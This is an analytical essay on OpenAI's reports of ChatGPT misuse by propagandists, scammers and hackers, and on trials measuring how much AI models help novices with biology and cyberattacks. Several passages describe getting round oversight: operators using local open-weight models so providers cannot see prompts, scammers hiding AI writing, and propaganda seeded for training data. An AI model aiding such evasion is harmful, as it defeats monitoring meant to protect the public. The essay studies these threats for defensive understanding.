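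The Russian operation behind the Latin American "think tank", which OpenAI rated Category 5 in October, went further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operation "Dark Clark". According to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the think tank presented itself as a center for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and their original research made up much of what it published. Beyond office work, the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

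Bot Mutiny notes that Dark Clark's operators said news outlets had picked up their false stories. People reporting to a superior have good reason to exaggerate, so such claims need independent confirmation.

OpenAI's October report also covered an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes a network of seven fake Western journalists with nearly 100 articles, and more posts after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026.

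At least five operations from OpenAI's 2026 reports rated 3 or higher, compared with two of the eleven from 2025. "Most covert propaganda reached few real people" therefore describes the 2025 cases better than the 2026 ones. Because OpenAI selects its cases, this doesn't prove that propaganda in general is spreading further. Several of the more successful operations depended on news sites, false experts or accounts that already had followers, all of which propagandists used before they had language models.

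### Influence the scale can't detect

Some operations don't need a large audience. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a commercial service that used its model Claude to run fake political personas for clients. Anthropic called for new ways to evaluate operations that build relationships and become part of communities, because the Breakout Scale focuses on viral impact. A fake persona that earns the trust of a few dozen activists might influence them considerably without producing a popular post.

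*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, develops this objection. It proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, the way personas become part of communities, and information contained in AI models. The last matters because propagandists can publish text for AI developers to collect as training data, and a chatbot may later repeat the text's claims to users even if hardly anyone reads the original page.

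There are signs of these problems in the 2025 cases. A website in the pro-Russian Pravda network regularly copied Helgoland Bite's Telegram posts word for word. OpenAI did not say that the operators were trying to influence AI models, but such copies put more propaganda where developers might collect it, whether or not people read it. VAGue Focus is a clearer example of hidden activity. Its operators posed as journalists and consultants to gather intelligence, and drafted an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy. OpenAI rated only the public part of the operation and said it had too little evidence to judge the rest.

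Experiments suggest that private conversation deserves particular attention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations with one OpenAI model changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word written message did, and conversations with another changed them 52% more. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

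*Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) examined a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI to produce articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI seems to have increased this site's output without lowering its quality.

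Neither experiment shows that propagandists can easily find an audience, because the researchers recruited people to read the articles or talk to the models. Most of the operators in OpenAI's 2025 cases struggled to get anyone's attention. They also mostly wrote short public comments and articles, which give a model little chance to respond to a reader's doubts. Still, the results suggest that an operation that found people willing to talk with it could change more minds than its public posts would indicate.

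The Breakout Scale is still useful for the purpose Nimmo gave it. Researchers can apply the same criteria to operations from different countries and years, and correct a rating when new evidence appears, as OpenAI did with Stop News. Private influence is much harder to compare, because outside researchers can rarely see the messages or know what the recipients believed beforehand. Any replacement for the scale would need this data from platforms, AI companies or the targets.

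An operation with a low rating can still harm someone. The false accusation against Mahrang Baloch could hurt her even if most of the comments under the video were fake.

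## What the reports can show about how much AI helps attackers

Uplift depends on what an attacker could have done without the model, which OpenAI's records of ChatGPT use can't show. A model can supply a skill, such as a language or programming. It can also save time, let one person do more at once, or replace someone the attacker would have had to pay. An attacker may get some of these gains without the others. A scam center that needs to hold thousands of conversations may benefit most from cheap translation, while someone who has never written malware mainly needs programming skill.

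How much ChatGPT helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker would use instead. If OpenAI bans a scammer who can carry on with another company's model, ChatGPT gave little help, even if AI in general helped a lot.

A reader of the 2025 reports might still conclude that AI gives attackers little help. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The accounts OpenAI banned are typical of misuse.
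2. What these users got from the models was already publicly available.
3. A model adds little when it supplies something publicly available.
4. What was true of the models of 2025 is true of later ones.

OpenAI does not make this whole argument. Its October 2025 summary reports no novel offensive capabilities, but in the same paragraph OpenAI says it is strengthening its safeguards as its models become more capable.

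CyberScoop read OpenAI's October report as more evidence that attackers use AI to automate and improve established hacking methods, which could still be a large benefit. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, which cites AI platforms' own reporting as evidence that attackers use generative AI. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, cited industry reports of misuse when arguing for experiments to test uplift.

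### Whom OpenAI catches

OpenAI can ban people only if they use its models and it notices them. Several of its 2025 cases overlapped with activity that security firms or other technology companies had already described. Known groups are easier to recognize and more likely to have established methods, so OpenAI's sample may favor the claim that attackers add AI to what they already do. Someone who invented a new kind of crime with ChatGPT would not match any earlier description. But OpenAI probably also misses many people who ask for a few translations and gain very little, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

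Attackers also divide their work between models. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting threat actors who appeared to use several models. In such cases, OpenAI's ChatGPT records may cover only a small part of how the attackers used AI.

"Peer Review", from the February 2025 report, is an example. Its users, who probably worked in China, had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a surveillance tool. According to the pitches, which OpenAI could not verify, the tool analyzed posts on platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, looked for calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. One user also asked ChatGPT to debug code for the tool. That code most often named a small version of Meta's Llama as the model for the analysis. Llama is an *open-weight* model, which people can download and run on their own computers,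 where Meta can't read their prompts or ban them.

ChatGPT helped with programming and marketing in this case. If the tool worked as its makers claimed, Llama did the surveillance and could have processed far more foreign posts than a human team. OpenAI said that assessing the impact would require information from others, including whoever operated any open-source models. When a model runs locally, that information may have to come from the people who built the surveillance tool.

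In mid-October 2025, a user linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan included posting negative comments, sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and accusing Takaichi of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused to help, according to OpenAI's February 2026 report.

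About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. It covered five of the plan's six themes and named a hashtag the operators had launched. OpenAI found the hashtag on several platforms, alongside memes about Takaichi that its models did not appear to have made.

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and described an effort with 300 operators in one province alone. The teams supposedly used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with models they ran themselves, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but some of the activity it found online closely matched the user's descriptions.

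ChatGPT seems to have helped the Takaichi campaign only a little. The user already had a detailed plan and a large organization, and ChatGPT's refusal doesn't seem to have stopped the campaign. But the case also shows that OpenAI's records can badly understate attackers' use of AI. If the user had not come back for help with paperwork, OpenAI would have seen only a refused request and could reasonably have counted it as a success for its safeguards.

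This doesn't show that the other models helped much. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its tweets typically had no engagement. In another update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments. Some of the more harmful tactics needed little AI. The user claimed that operators had filed thousands of false reports against a critic, Hui Bo, to get his X account restricted. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account but could not confirm why.

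Attackers with access to local models also may not always prefer them. The Chinese operators who posted about American data centers in 2026 used ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it could not determine why they chose an American model over a Chinese one. They may have found ChatGPT better at imitating Americans, or more convenient. If it was better, OpenAI's models gave them some advantage over using other AI.

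### When public information isn't enough

Most of what the hackers in OpenAI's 2025 cases got from the model was probably already public, but that doesn't show how much the model helped them. Controlled trials can test this by giving two groups the same tasks, one with an AI model and the other with only the ordinary internet. OpenAI's case studies have no such comparison group.

Trials are especially important in biology, because none of the three 2025 reports contains a case involving biological weapons. That absence doesn't show that AI would be useless to someone trying to make such a weapon.

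For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

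Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have been a slight hindrance or a substantial help.

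The AI group tended to get further before failing, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and the people using them found them less helpful as the weeks went by.

The effect was much larger when the whole task took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The novices without AI could also use the internet, so this is fairly direct evidence that a model can add a lot to what people can find online. But answering questions about biology is easier than making an experiment work, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that much of the difficulty is in the laboratory work.

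RAND's trial, which the UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned, did not find a similarly large effect for hacking, even though hacking also takes place on a computer. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three practice attacks to carry out from start to finish. Half of the participants had AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

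On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but its effects on completion were generally not significant. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference was not significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting than with finishing. Safeguards may have reduced the effect, because half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

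These trials are some evidence that AI added little to public sources in 2025, at least when beginners tried long and difficult tasks. But so few people succeeded that a moderate benefit would have been hard to detect. The participants also differed from many of the people OpenAI banned, who were experienced and worked in organized groups. None of the trials measured what seems to have been ChatGPT's main benefit to scammers, which was letting them hold more conversations in more languages at a lower cost.

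### Why the 2025 results may not last

A few months after the hacking trial ended, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using two Claude models available in April 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. The prompts required no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

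The follow-up used newer models and had them carry out the attacks themselves, whereas the earlier chatbots had advised a person. A would-be attacker benefits from both changes, but they were made together, so the follow-up can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The targets were also easier than many real ones, because nobody was defending them. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may help defenders too. Their result makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to what beginners could do in 2026, but it doesn't mean that a beginner can break into a well-defended company.

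Broader measurements also show rapid change. The AI Security Institute tracks the longest hacking tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long it estimates a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year.

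OpenAI's own assessments also changed. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, stated that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose such risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates this ability "Critical", a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received.

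Astra could therefore, in principle, provide the kind of novel help that OpenAI had not found in its 2025 cases. OpenAI released the model anyway, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that these protections may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic has separated access to its strongest model in a similar way. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could use the model's hacking abilities to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are also a single underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations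 doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos 5.2.

Developers have also loosened some restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic began blocking about 85% fewer biology requests because it had been stopping too many harmless ones. It still blocked work that could serve either medicine or weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

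Companies have good reasons to restrict access to these models before anyone gets hurt, and the restrictions may work, so restricted access is not evidence that attackers have already gained much from the models. But the restrictions change how to read future threat reports. In early 2025, OpenAI could cite the limits of its models as a reason attackers gained little. If it finds that attackers gain equally little from Astra, the likelier explanation will be that its safeguards and bans are working. That finding would offer no reassurance about a similarly capable model without them.

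### What attackers give away

Using ChatGPT can also harm an attacker, because OpenAI may be watching. In its June 2025 case on fake IT workers, OpenAI argued that building AI into every step probably made the attackers' scheme more efficient but also "increased their exposure". Investigators could follow the whole process and warn other companies about each stage.

In a more concrete example from the February 2025 report, hackers with possible North Korean links pasted in code that included previously unknown web addresses for their programs. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors can now reliably detect the programs. The hackers probably lost more from this exposure than they gained by saving some time on debugging. The user who described China's "cyber special operations" revealed even more to get help with editing.

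This is a reason to think that ChatGPT's net benefit to attackers is smaller than its help with individual tasks suggests. But it applies only when OpenAI notices the user, and it doesn't apply to a model like the Llama version in the Peer Review code. As open-weight models improve, attackers will give up less quality by using them to avoid being watched.

Bans don't always end an operation. OpenAI believes that the people behind High Five, the Philippine commenting campaign, tried several times to return. After WhatsApp banned one scam center's fake investment groups, the scammers told targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. Other scammers told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI writing.

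OpenAI also points to the people ChatGPT protects. It estimates that scam-spotting outnumbers scamming by up to three to one, but its publications use different units for the comparison. The newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* credits the estimate to Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI investigator. The newsletter compares the number of people seeking protection with the number of attempts by scammers, and puts scam checks at about 15 million messages a month. *Scam operations* (2025) compares how often each use occurs. In a recap of an OpenAI event, Stubbs compares "interactions" with attempts.

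None of these accounts explains how OpenAI counted, and the ratio could change considerably depending on whether it compares users or messages. One worried person might send a single screenshot, while a scam worker might translate messages all day. If the ratio compares messages, 15 million checks would imply at least 5 million messages from scammers every month. To count scammers, OpenAI would also have to recognize them, which is difficult when most of their requests are for simple tasks like translation. Any it missed would make the ratio look too favorable. Even an accurate ratio would only compare two uses of ChatGPT, without measuring uplift.

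### OpenAI's interest in the conclusions

OpenAI sells access to the models it is assessing. If attackers gain only efficiency from AI, the company has a stronger case for keeping its products widely available and for avoiding strict regulation. Its report summaries from June and October 2025 also make policy arguments. They mention OpenAI's submission to the White House on the US AI Action Plan and call for "common-sense rules" and "democratic AI".

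Some of these interests favor emphasizing the threat rather than playing it down. Cases about Chinese operators support OpenAI's argument that America needs to stay ahead in AI. The June 2026 report calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". A "Critical" rating for Astra acknowledges that the product is dangerous, but it also advertises it as very capable.

In OpenAI's defense, it has published cases that reflect badly on its models, such as the Date Bait scam and the propaganda that reached mainstream news sites. It could have disclosed much less if it only wanted to look harmless. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also shared information on both of its October 2026 propaganda cases with the relevant authorities.

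Outsiders have confirmed some of the findings too. Meta investigated the romance scam from the February 2025 report and traced it to a new scam compound in Cambodia. The security firms Volexity and Proofpoint had separately described hacking that overlapped with the activity of the Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts OpenAI reported. This makes OpenAI's descriptions of who the attackers were and what they did more credible. But readers still depend largely on OpenAI's judgment of how much ChatGPT contributed.

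Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat investigators build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. They also want regulators to require developers to report how much their models could help attackers. If such a database included what attackers could do before they used a model, outside researchers could begin to check OpenAI's conclusions.
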